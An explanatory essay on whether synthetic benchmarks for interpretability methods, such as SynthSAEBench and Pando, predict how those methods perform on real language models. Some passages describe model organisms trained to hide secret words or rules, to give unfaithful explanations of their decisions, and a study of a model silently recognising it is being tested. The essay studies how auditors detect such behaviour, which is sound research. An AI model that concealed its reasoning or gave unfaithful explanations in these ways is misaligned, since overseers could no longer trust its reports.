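# Do synthetic benchmarks for interpretability methods predict performance on real language models?

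## What synthetic benchmarks are and what it means for them to predict

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside neural networks to find out what a language model represents as it processes a text and how those representations produce its output. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers have invented many methods for turning these numbers into something a person can read, and AI developers use some of them when they audit a new model before release. Deciding which methods to trust is harder, because nobody has a list of what a real model represents to check their output against.

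*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) looked for evaluation awareness in Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning cases where the model represents its situation as a test but writes nothing to that effect. The researchers could not verify any single reading, so they tested a weaker claim, that such readings would come up more often on test transcripts than in ordinary user traffic, and less often once they rewrote the inputs to look realistic. Both predictions held. This is decent evidence that the method picks up something related to evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show how often its readings are wrong. A cruder method that merely reacted to stilted, test-like prose might also pass both checks.

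A synthetic benchmark avoids the problem because its builders put in the answer that the methods must find. The recipe they use to generate test cases, including its many settings, is called the data-generating process. Since they know the right answer for every case, they can score and rank any number of methods. That ranking may not hold on a real model.

### The methods

Most of the methods rely on the idea of a feature, a property that a model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activation space. A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a feature. Researchers collect the model's activations on texts labelled for some property, such as past or present tense, and fit a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports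 that probes recover linguistic properties with similar accuracy whether or not the network's task required them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector *a* as a sum,

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where *b* and the directions dᵢ are the same for all inputs, and nearly all the coefficients fᵢ are zero on any one input. Each learned unit, with its direction, is a latent, and the hope is that each latent matches one feature. But training only pushes for accurate reconstruction with few active latents. Nothing in it rewards a latent for matching a feature.

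The logit lens multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the matrix that the model uses at the end to score possible next tokens. This gives a ranked list of tokens before the model has finished its computation. Gradient attribution computes how steeply the output changes with each part of the input and treats the parts with the largest effect as important. In circuit discovery, researchers look for the subset of a network's components that carries out a task, typically by replacing a component's activations with those from a different input and checking whether the answer changes. In activation steering, they add a chosen vector to the activations while the model is generating text and observe how the text changes.

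Two newer methods use a language model as the interpreter. An activation oracle is a model finetuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained one on about a million examples. A natural-language autoencoder, the method in the evaluation-awareness case, is a pair of models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The two are trained together to reduce the reconstruction error.

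Both kinds of interpreter produce fluent answers, which makes their mistakes hard to spot. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, so a correct answer may add nothing to what a reader could learn from the text itself. Natural-language autoencoders tend to produce descriptions that match the theme but get details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that, for a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions.

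### Where the builders put the answer

The most controlled option is to make the activations artificially. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, did a version of this because, as they put it, "we don't have any ground truth for features". Their inputs are lists of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A tiny network squeezes the list *x* into *m* dimensions, fewer than *n*, and then tries to recover it:

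h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and column *i* of W is the direction that represents feature *i*. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on the sparsity S. When the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap, and it is a large part of why activations are hard to read.

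Later builders often skip the network and construct activations directly as sums of chosen directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The answer key then lists every direction, as well as which features were active in each sample and how strongly.

A second option is to build the answer into a network's weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short human-readable programs into working transformers, the architecture behind current language models. One of the programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far were the letter x. The compiled model passes 14 numbers from layer to layer. Twelve encode the input, one marks whether the current token is an x, and one holds the running fraction. A researcher can run an interpretability method on this network and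 check its output line by line against the program. But compiled networks are unrealistic, because most of their weights are zero and none of their features overlap. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more natural-looking networks around known circuits in *INTERPBENCH*.

Builders can also finetune an existing language model. The result is a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour so that researchers can test whether their methods find it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the Taboo models, 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT that each give the user hints towards a secret word but never state it. Casper, Li and colleagues did the equivalent with image classifiers in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). For instance, they trained one to label any picture containing a fork as a cicada.

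The more a test case resembles a real model, the less ground truth it provides for checking an interpretability method. For a Taboo model, the ground truth is a single word. The builders know which behaviour they trained in but have no record of how the network stores it.

Board-game models fall between synthetic benchmarks and real language models. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on 20 million random games of Othello, written as lists of moves. The board position can be computed from the moves, so the correct board is known exactly for every input. But researchers did not build a representation of the board into the network, so they had to test whether it had learned one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the evidence that it had. Probes recovered the full board from the activations, and when researchers edited this internal board, the predicted moves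 became legal for the edited position.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used Othello and chess models to test sparse autoencoders. For each property on a list, such as "a knight on f3", they find the latent that best predicts it, score the match, and average the scores over the list. They concede that the score is sensitive to researchers' preconceptions, because a latent that tracks something real but unlisted adds nothing to it. The games may also be a poor stand-in for language. According to *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), far more features are active at once in Othello-GPT than in a language model, so Othello-GPT poses a different problem for a method tuned to find a few active features.

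### When the planted answer is not the one the model uses

Suppose that in a benchmark's data, either of two columns is enough to predict the label. A network trained on this data may rely on one column and ignore the other. A method that reports only the column the network uses describes the network correctly but fails the test, because the benchmark's answer key lists both columns.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two notions of truth. The first is what the data-generating process makes relevant to the label. The second is what actually influences the model's prediction, even if that is a spurious pattern. An interpretability method is supposed to find the second, but a benchmark that plants its answers in the data provides the first, and *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that there is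 "no guarantee that the network will use the same features".

In the toy models, for example, when features are always active, three of the five planted features have no direction in the network, so no method could find them. Even when every feature is equally important, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports a regime where the network leaves out some features to fit in the rest.

Othello-GPT shows a subtler mismatch. A linear probe can read the board from the network, but only if the researcher labels each square "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. An answer key that used black and white would have counted the probe as a failure. There is also evidence that the network represents the board incompletely. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that this is especially true of different positions that allow the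 same legal moves. This makes sense, since distinguishing those positions would do little to help a network trained only to predict legal moves.

Compiling a known algorithm into a network's weights gives an exact answer to check an interpretability method against, but that answer can stop being exact when the network is made more realistic. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting program into fewer dimensions. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. It apparently stored each token's target position as a single number, whereas the program used a separate slot for each possible position. The compiler's annotations therefore no longer described the network exactly.

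Miró-Nicolau and colleagues address this by measuring the ground truth on the trained model itself. They remove one component of the input and record how much the prediction changes. This works because they control the inputs and can remove a part cleanly, but removing part of a natural sentence usually leaves one unlike anything the model saw in training.

### Three meanings of "predict"

A synthetic benchmark could predict that a method works at all on real models, how well it will score there, or which of several methods will do better. People conflate these predictions, but they need quite different evidence.

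To count as working at all, a method must beat some trivial alternative. Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution tools images containing the trigger for a planted behaviour and tested only whether the tools highlighted it. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, which ignores the network entirely. Such a failure is informative even if the test is artificial, but a success carries over less easily to other settings. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, inferred things like a writer's native language more accurately from the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either input, which leaves far less room for such descriptions to improve accuracy.

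Predicting the score is the most demanding of the three, because a raw score means little without context. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading a probe's score against a floor (what simple inputs already predict) and a ceiling (what the full input could predict). In one experiment, Garg changed the test data, and the share of variance that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about the same share of the available range (78% before the change and 82% after), so the lower score need not mean that the network's representation had got worse. If scores move this much for one probe on one network, a score from artificial data is a poor forecast of the score on a frontier model.

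Methods can rank in the same order on two tasks even when their scores differ widely. On a task where a model follows hidden instructions, the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues reached 59% accuracy, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. On Taboo, the figures were 21% and 4%. The 59% would have been a very poor forecast of the oracles' score on Taboo, but they beat the earlier methods on both tasks. The order among the earlier methods was less stable. The best of them relied on the logit lens for those two tasks and on sparse autoencoders for a third, in which the model conceals what it has learned about the user's gender. A benchmark can also predict scores closely and get the order wrong. If three methods score 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 on a benchmark and 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 on a real model, every benchmark score is within 0.02 of the real one, but the order is reversed.

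The ranking of methods also depends on the score used. On real models, researchers often use a proxy metric, a score that stands in for the unknown true quality of a method. For a natural-language autoencoder, the obvious proxy is how well it rebuilds activations. Bazzani and Mossing found that this kept improving throughout training, but after roughly the first fifth of training, the descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written. Ranking by reconstruction would therefore favor the last version of the autoencoder, even though an earlier one was better for dating books.

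The rest of the argument is mostly about order, since an auditor with limited time has to choose between methods. The term for one benchmark's ordering holding in another setting is ranking transfer, and the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Give each of *n* methods its rank in both settings, let dᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of method *i*, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

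ρ is +1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a benchmark ranks five methods, and the third and fourth change places on the real model. Two of the rank differences are 1 and the others are 0, so their squares add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 6(2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. If the first and last change places instead, ρ falls to −0.6.

Swapping the top two methods gives the same 0.9 as swapping two adjacent methods in the middle, but only the swap at the top changes which method the auditor should pick. High values can also occur by chance when few methods are compared. Five methods have 120 possible orders, and five of those reach 0.9 or more, so a random order gets there about 4% of the time. With three methods, a random order matches perfectly one time in six.

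Researchers commonly take one of three positions on how far method rankings from synthetic benchmarks should transfer to real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat a synthetic benchmark as a test that methods must pass, because a method that fails on data built to satisfy its assumptions is unlikely to succeed on a real model. Sceptics argue that results from a simulation mostly reflect its builders' assumptions. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) supports this worry with evidence that scores shift with the way a model organism was trained. Others prefer to test methods directly on real models and judge them by whether they help people do something useful that simpler tools do not.

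## The case for synthetic benchmarks as a test that methods must pass

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can only work well if a model's activations are, at least roughly, sums of a few feature directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Nobody knows how well it describes real models, but researchers can easily make artificial data that satisfies it exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write in SynthSAEBench's documentation that if an SAE architecture can't recover the features even under these conditions, "there's little reason to expect it to work on a real model".

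Their other argument is that synthetic data makes failures easier to diagnose. When an SAE scores badly on a real model, it may have missed the features, the score may be noisy, or the model may not represent things as directions at all. Researchers can't tell which without knowing the true features. With synthetic data, they know the features are there and can change one property of the data at a time to see what the failure depends on.

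SAE researchers often use synthetic data, but they tend to build a new dataset for each paper, sometimes with fewer than ten features. SynthSAEBench is meant to be a shared benchmark large enough to be hard.

### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw the 16,384 feature directions at random and then push them apart, but some overlap is unavoidable in only 768 dimensions. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.

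The benchmark then gives each feature a probability of firing, or being present in a given sample. These probabilities follow Zipf's law, the pattern in natural text where a few words are very common and most are rare. The most common feature fires in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%.

Real features also tend to occur together. To imitate this, the generator draws one number gᵢ per feature from a standard bell curve, with some correlation between the numbers, and compares each with a threshold:

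zᵢ = 1 if gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), otherwise zᵢ = 0

Here pᵢ is the feature's firing probability, zᵢ = 1 means that it fires, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. A feature with a 40% chance of firing fires when its number is above 0.25, while one with a 0.05% chance fires when its number is above 3.29. If two features have positively correlated numbers, they fire together more often than they would by chance, but each keeps its own overall rate. With the benchmark's settings, these correlations are weak, typically about 0.05 in either direction.

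Hierarchy makes features depend on each other much more strongly. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 family trees, where each feature in the first three generations has four children. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one of the four siblings can fire at a time. This imitates how every golden retriever is a dog and every dog is an animal, but no animal is both a dog and a bird. A child also fires more strongly when its parent fires more strongly. The remaining 5,504 features are not in any tree.

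Finally, each firing feature gets a strength cᵢ, which averages 5 for the commonest features and falls to 4 for the rarest. The activation is the sum of the firing features' directions, weighted by strength, plus a constant vector:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

About 34 features contribute to an average sample. An SAE trains on 200 million of these activations without being given the feature directions, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. It has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. The builders gave it fewer latents than features because they expect the same is true of SAEs on real models.

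### What the scores measure and how SAEs did

Two scores compare a trained SAE with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether its latents point in the right directions. An algorithm pairs every latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the score is the average over those pairs:

MCC = (1/L) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

L is the number of latents, wⱼ is the direction of latent *j*, and dᵢ is the direction of the feature paired with it. A perfect match would give 1, but an SAE this narrow probably can't reach 1. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026), a decoder with 4,096 latents reached only about 0.87 even when Chanin trained it on the true feature activations.

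The F1 score measures how well each latent detects the feature it resembles most. Precision P is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, recall R is the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent fires, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A latent that fires on every occurrence but is wrong half the time it fires has an F1 of 0.67. The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

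Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five SAE architectures:

- The standard L1 version penalises the total activation of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero.
- BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of samples.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold below which it stays off.
- Matryoshka SAEs must reconstruct the activation several times over, using the first 128 latents alone, then the first 512, and so on. This pushes general features into the early latents.
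- Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time. They find the latent that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat the search on what is left.

The table shows the results when an average of 25 latents are active, which is about how many of the 4,096 most common features fire in a typical sample.

| Architecture | F1 | MCC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
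| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| Standard L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

Variance explained, the usual measure of reconstruction, would have been a poor guide to detector quality here. Matching Pursuit reconstructs the activations best but has the worst detectors, while Matryoshka has the best detectors and the second-worst reconstruction. The rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.3. Differences between random seeds don't explain the gaps, since the standard deviation of F1 across training runs was below 0.005.

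Matryoshka's lead is less consistent on MCC than on F1. With 20 active latents instead of 25, BatchTopK has the higher MCC, 0.753 against 0.746. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute Matryoshka's weakness with fewer active latents to latents that almost never fire, which they regard as a training problem rather than an architectural flaw.

Linear probes trained on the same activations, with the true firings as labels, reached an average F1 of 0.974. A linear method can therefore detect the features, but the SAEs fail to find them without labels, and even the best architecture scores well below the probes. This is good evidence for the diagnostic argument, because defenders of SAEs can't explain the failure here by saying that the features may not be linear, as they can when SAEs perform poorly on language models.

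Known features also helped explain the odd result for Matching Pursuit. When the builders reduced the number of dimensions, which made the features overlap more, its reconstruction improved while its MCC and F1 fell. It was apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild the activation from the wrong features. On a real model, where the true features are unknown, researchers could not have measured MCC or F1, so the improved reconstruction would have looked like progress.

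### Whether the results transfer to real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to five patterns in their results that researchers had already seen in SAEs trained on language models:

1. Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of latent quality despite poor reconstruction.
2. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do badly on those tests.
3. SAE latents are worse detectors than supervised probes.
4. Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.
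5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

From this they conclude that "performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to results on real LLM SAEs". The evidence is too thin for that conclusion.

All five patterns were known before the benchmark existed, and reproducing known results is much weaker evidence than predicting new ones. The benchmark includes hierarchy because SAEs were known to struggle with it. Researchers had designed Matryoshka SAEs to cope with one of the problems that hierarchy causes, so their good performance on mostly hierarchical data isn't surprising. There is no sign, however, that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the settings until the right patterns appeared.

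The patterns are also qualitative, and only the first two bear on which architecture is better. The third compares SAEs as a group with probes. The fourth would hold for almost any detector, because one that fires more often catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. The fifth is a tie, so it gives no reason to choose one method over another.

The evidence for the first comes mainly from *SAEBench*, for which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs on two small language models and scored them with eight metrics. Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight, but Chanin (2026) later judged two of those five metrics too unreliable to use in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. The two benchmarks share only four architectures, and a random ranking of four would put Matryoshka first one time in four. Agreement about the winner is therefore weak evidence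 that the whole ranking transfers.

SAEBench didn't include Matching Pursuit, so the evidence for the second pattern comes from a smaller experiment. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), Chanin trained three Matching Pursuit SAEs on one layer of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the model's activations best but were worst for detecting labelled concepts from a few latents. They were also more prone to feature absorption, where a latent for a general feature stops firing on some examples because the latent for a more specific feature fires instead. These results agree with SynthSAEBench, but they come from a handful of SAEs, and Chanin describes the work as "not a rigorous analysis".

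The matches show that SynthSAEBench reproduces some important behaviour of real SAEs, which makes it more credible than a toy model with ten features. Showing that its rankings transfer to language models would require testing more architectures, ideally new ones that researchers rank on SynthSAEBench before ranking them on language models.

Elsewhere in the paper, the builders are more cautious than in their conclusion about transfer. They accept that some real features may not be single directions, and that the benchmark simplifies correlations and hierarchy. They had no way to know the right number of features, degree of overlap or depth of hierarchy to use. They worry most about "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks they haven't thought to include. They recommend using SynthSAEBench to develop and debug architectures, then checking the promising ones on real models.

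### Pando and models that won't explain themselves

SynthSAEBench only tests SAEs. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) extends the same kind of argument to more methods, using language models trained to follow hidden rules. Zhong and colleagues were concerned that many tests of this kind are too easy to pass without looking inside the model. If an investigator can learn the planted behaviour by asking the model about it, a tool that also reveals the behaviour adds nothing.

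Each Pando model is given ten named fields and makes a yes-or-no decision. The scenarios are buying a car, choosing a film and deciding whether something violates a policy. In the car scenario, the fields include brand, price, horsepower and condition. The hidden rule is a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests such as "is the car used?" followed by "is the price below $30,000?". The tree uses between one and four of the ten fields, and the model's decision depends only on those.

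Zhong and colleagues finetuned Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples of each rule and kept only models that followed their rule at least 95% of the time. They also controlled what the models learned to say about their decisions:

- Models in the faithful condition learn to give the true reason after each answer.
- Models in the no-explanation condition learn only the answers.
- Models in the unfaithful condition learn to give a confident reason that cites fields with no role in the rule.

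With 20 models for every combination of scenario, tree depth and condition, this makes 720 models.

Each test of a method gives an investigator ten inputs with the finetuned model's decisions, plus the method's output on those inputs. The investigator is a pair of language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 writes a guess at the rule behind the decisions, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is how often the predictions match the finetuned model's decisions. A baseline investigator gets only the ten inputs and their decisions.

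They also prove a limit on how much any internal tool could help. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc\* is the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. The left inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. The right inequality holds because the best predictor picks the likelier answer, so the tool can improve its accuracy by at most the average amount by which W shifts the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that average shift in terms of I.

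For example, learning the result of a fair coin flip provides 0.69 nats (a unit of information). A tool that provides 0.02 nats about the decision could raise the best possible accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If a faithful explanation already determines every decision, I is zero and no tool can raise the best possible accuracy.

The bound applies to ideal predictors, though, and GPT-5.1 is not one, so a tool might help it just by drawing its attention to a pattern already in the ten examples. The main experiment also doesn't directly measure the quantity in the bound, because no investigator received both the model's explanation and a tool's output. It compares each source of information with the ten examples alone.

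The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over scenarios and tree depths. RelP (relevance patching) is a variant of gradient attribution that modifies the backward calculation through the network. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to map the chain of internal features leading to an answer.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
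| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explain themselves faithfully, reading the explanation works best. When they don't, the gradient methods add about 3 to 5 points, and the logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing give no reliable benefit. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the smaller gains are not very certain. But every method was tested on the same models and examples, which makes the comparison more reliable than the separate margins suggest. The gradient methods' advantage is clearer on the simpler problem of naming the fields that matter. Without explanations, the investigator had an F1 score of 78% with RelP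 and 62% with the examples alone. It often found the right fields but got the thresholds wrong.

Zhong and colleagues also tested a baseline that never looks inside the model. Their program generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest on each new input. It scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with unfaithful ones, close to the gradient methods in both cases. The program has an unfair advantage because it was designed for rules that are trees. But it shows that someone who knows the form of the answer can get most of the accuracy RelP adds without looking inside the model. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know that form.

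Because the builders knew the rules, they could also investigate why most of the tools failed. For the car models, they analyzed what each method's importance scores for the fields depended on. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only about 2% of the variation in the logit lens scores, which depended mostly on which field was being scored, whatever the rule. The logit lens could show that the model was processing a car's price, but not whether the price affected the decision.

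### When failing an easy test counts against a method

Both benchmark papers describe their benchmarks as lower bounds. Zhong and colleagues reason that if methods struggle "even in this favorable, simplified setting", they are unlikely to manage a real audit. This inference is valid if any method that works on real models would also work on the benchmark. That requires the benchmark to be easier in every way that matters to the method, not just simpler overall. For example, face-recognition software built for photographs may fail on a line drawing, which is simpler than a photograph but lacks the shading and texture the software uses.

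For SAEs in general, SynthSAEBench comes fairly close to meeting this condition. Its activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume. The standard L1 SAE gets an F1 score of 0.556, compared with 0.974 for a linear probe, and it's hard to think of anything in a real model that would make the same task easier for the SAE.

But the benchmark may be harder than real models in one respect, the overlap between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They also calculate that even ten trillion features would overlap less than that in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions. If real features are spread out as evenly as the calculation assumes, overlap is a bigger problem on SynthSAEBench than in large language models. This matters most for Matching Pursuit, which appears to go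 wrong by exploiting overlap.

Matching Pursuit also illustrates how a synthetic benchmark can lack structure that a method relies on. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) designed it for features that are at right angles across levels of a hierarchy but may point in similar directions within a level. After choosing a latent, the method subtracts that latent's contribution and searches what is left, so it can separate a parent from its child. SynthSAEBench's hierarchy affects only which features fire together. The benchmark draws feature directions at random, so the features for two breeds of dog are no more likely to point in similar directions than any other pair.

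Costa and colleagues built a small tree of 20 features with the intended geometry and compared four architectures on it, including Matryoshka. Only Matching Pursuit recovered the relationships both within and between levels, as long as the features at each level were not too similar. Both benchmarks satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, but they rank Matching Pursuit and Matryoshka in opposite orders.

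The choice between them therefore depends on which geometry real language models have. Chanin's experiment on Gemma-2-2B supports SynthSAEBench's result, since Matching Pursuit did worse there even on absorption, a problem it was supposed to reduce. This evidence from a real model is a reason to doubt Matching Pursuit. Failure on SynthSAEBench alone would not have justified rejecting it.

Pando has a similar weakness. The SAEs in the experiment learned their latents from Gemma before Zhong and colleagues finetuned it. A rule about buying cars that Gemma learned only in finetuning may have no latent of its own, whereas a behaviour from a model's original training might have one, so a real behaviour could be easier to find with an SAE than a Pando rule. But auditors may well have to use SAEs that nobody has updated for the latest version of a model, in which case the test is fair.

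Zhong and colleagues partly addressed this by mixing general text into the finetuning data, which might keep the model closer to the one the tools were built for. They concluded that this made no real difference. In one version with web text, however, the logit lens beat the ten-examples baseline by 4.4 points, about as much as RelP did in the main experiment. In a version with instruction-following text, it was 1.1 points below the baseline. Each version had only 60 models, so the difference may be due to chance, but the tools' failure seems less certain than it does from the main results alone.

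Pando may also make the gradient methods look better than they would in a real audit. They score the input words by their influence on the decision, and in Pando those words contain everything the decision depends on. A real auditor may be looking for something like a hidden goal, which may not correspond to any word in the prompt.

Whether it makes sense to reject methods that fail a benchmark depends on how often good methods fail it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 new methods work on real models, and that half of the other 80 pass the benchmark anyway. If 19 of the 20 good methods pass, only one of the 41 methods that fail is good, so rejecting everything that fails is very sensible. But if the benchmark lacks something that many good methods need, and only 12 of the 20 pass, then 8 of the 48 methods that fail are good. That is 17%, hardly lower than the 20% among all 100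 methods.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing, even when the benchmark works as intended. In the first case, only 19 of the 59 methods that pass are good, so a method that passes is still more likely than not to fail on real models. The lower-bound argument doesn't make passing stronger evidence, because it covers only methods that fail. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that success on Pando doesn't guarantee success on harder tasks.

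The argument also needs a pass mark. Pando has a natural one, beating the baseline that sees only the ten examples, but SynthSAEBench has none. Every architecture fell short of the probes, so requiring SAEs to match the probes would reject all of them, including those that researchers use on real models. In practice, people use the scores to decide that one SAE is better than another, which requires the rankings to transfer to real models. The lower-bound argument gives no reason to expect that an SAE with an F1 of 0.88 will beat one with 0.73 on a language model.

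A high score on a synthetic benchmark guarantees little about performance on language models. Chanin had Claude Opus 4.6 work on SAE designs for SynthSAEBench, and within about two days it had raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised probes. One of the changes was a new encoder that refines its choice of latents over several steps. Chanin reported that on language models this encoder "seems to break" at one setting, and that any benefit at gentler settings was hard to distinguish from noise.

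## The case that a simulation mostly reports its own assumptions

Sceptics of synthetic benchmarks would expect some encoders to do well on SynthSAEBench and then fail on language models. They think a score on artificial data mostly measures how well a method's assumptions match the generator's, and those assumptions may not hold for a real model. Statisticians, who also compare methods on simulated data where they know the right answer, have argued about this for much longer than interpretability researchers.

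Much of the argument concerns treatment effects. Suppose a government wants to know how much a training programme raises earnings. People who join probably differ from people who don't in age, education and past earnings, so simply comparing the two groups mixes the programme's effect with those differences. Statisticians try to correct for this problem, called confounding, with many different formulas, called estimators. On real data they usually can't tell which estimator comes closest to the true effect, because nobody observes what the participants would have earned without the programme.

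### How to plan a simulation study

Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, propose a planning scheme with five parts, whose initials spell ADEMP:

- **Aims** are what the researchers want to learn, such as which of two estimators is more accurate in small samples.
- **Data-generating mechanisms** are the recipes for the artificial data, in other words the data-generating processes.
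- **Estimands** are the true quantities that the methods should recover, such as the programme's average effect on participants' earnings.
- **Methods** are the estimators under comparison, including the way researchers implement them.
- **Performance measures** are the scores. Bias is an estimator's average error, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, which equals the bias squared plus the variance.

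The scheme requires researchers to state choices that can determine which method performs best. Morris and colleagues want anyone comparing methods to ask whether the data-generating mechanism favours some of them, and how to check. Many researchers would struggle to answer. Of 100 simulation studies sampled from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*, 97 generated data from a formula, and 69 of those took none of the formula's values from real data.

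### Why more repetitions don't fix a wrong generator

Simulated data are random, so researchers generate many datasets and average the results. The error that remains because they ran only a limited number of repetitions is called Monte Carlo error. If θ is the true effect, θ̂ᵢ is the estimate from repetition *i*, and there are *n* repetitions, then

estimated bias = (1/n) Σ θ̂ᵢ − θ

Monte Carlo standard error = s / √n

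where *s* is the standard deviation of the estimates. If estimates of a programme's effect have a standard deviation of $800, then 100 repetitions give the bias to within a standard error of $80, and 10,000 repetitions give it to within $8. Of the 100 studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed, 93 didn't mention this error.

Monte Carlo error is only part of what can go wrong when researchers use a simulation to forecast performance on real data. Write P(sim) for a method's true average performance on the simulated data and P(real) for its performance on real data. Then

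estimate − P(real) = [estimate − P(sim)] + [P(sim) − P(real)]

More repetitions shrink the first bracket towards zero. The second bracket doesn't depend on the number of repetitions, so even a researcher with unlimited computing power would learn exactly how the method performs on simulated data but not how it performs on real data.

Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, constructed an example in which a simulation favors the less accurate method. They compared ordinary regression with a weighting method that makes the comparison group resemble the participants. In their data, participants' outcomes varied more than other people's, which made weighting more accurate. But one popular kind of simulation creates simulated participants from real non-participants, which removes the extra variation and makes regression look better.

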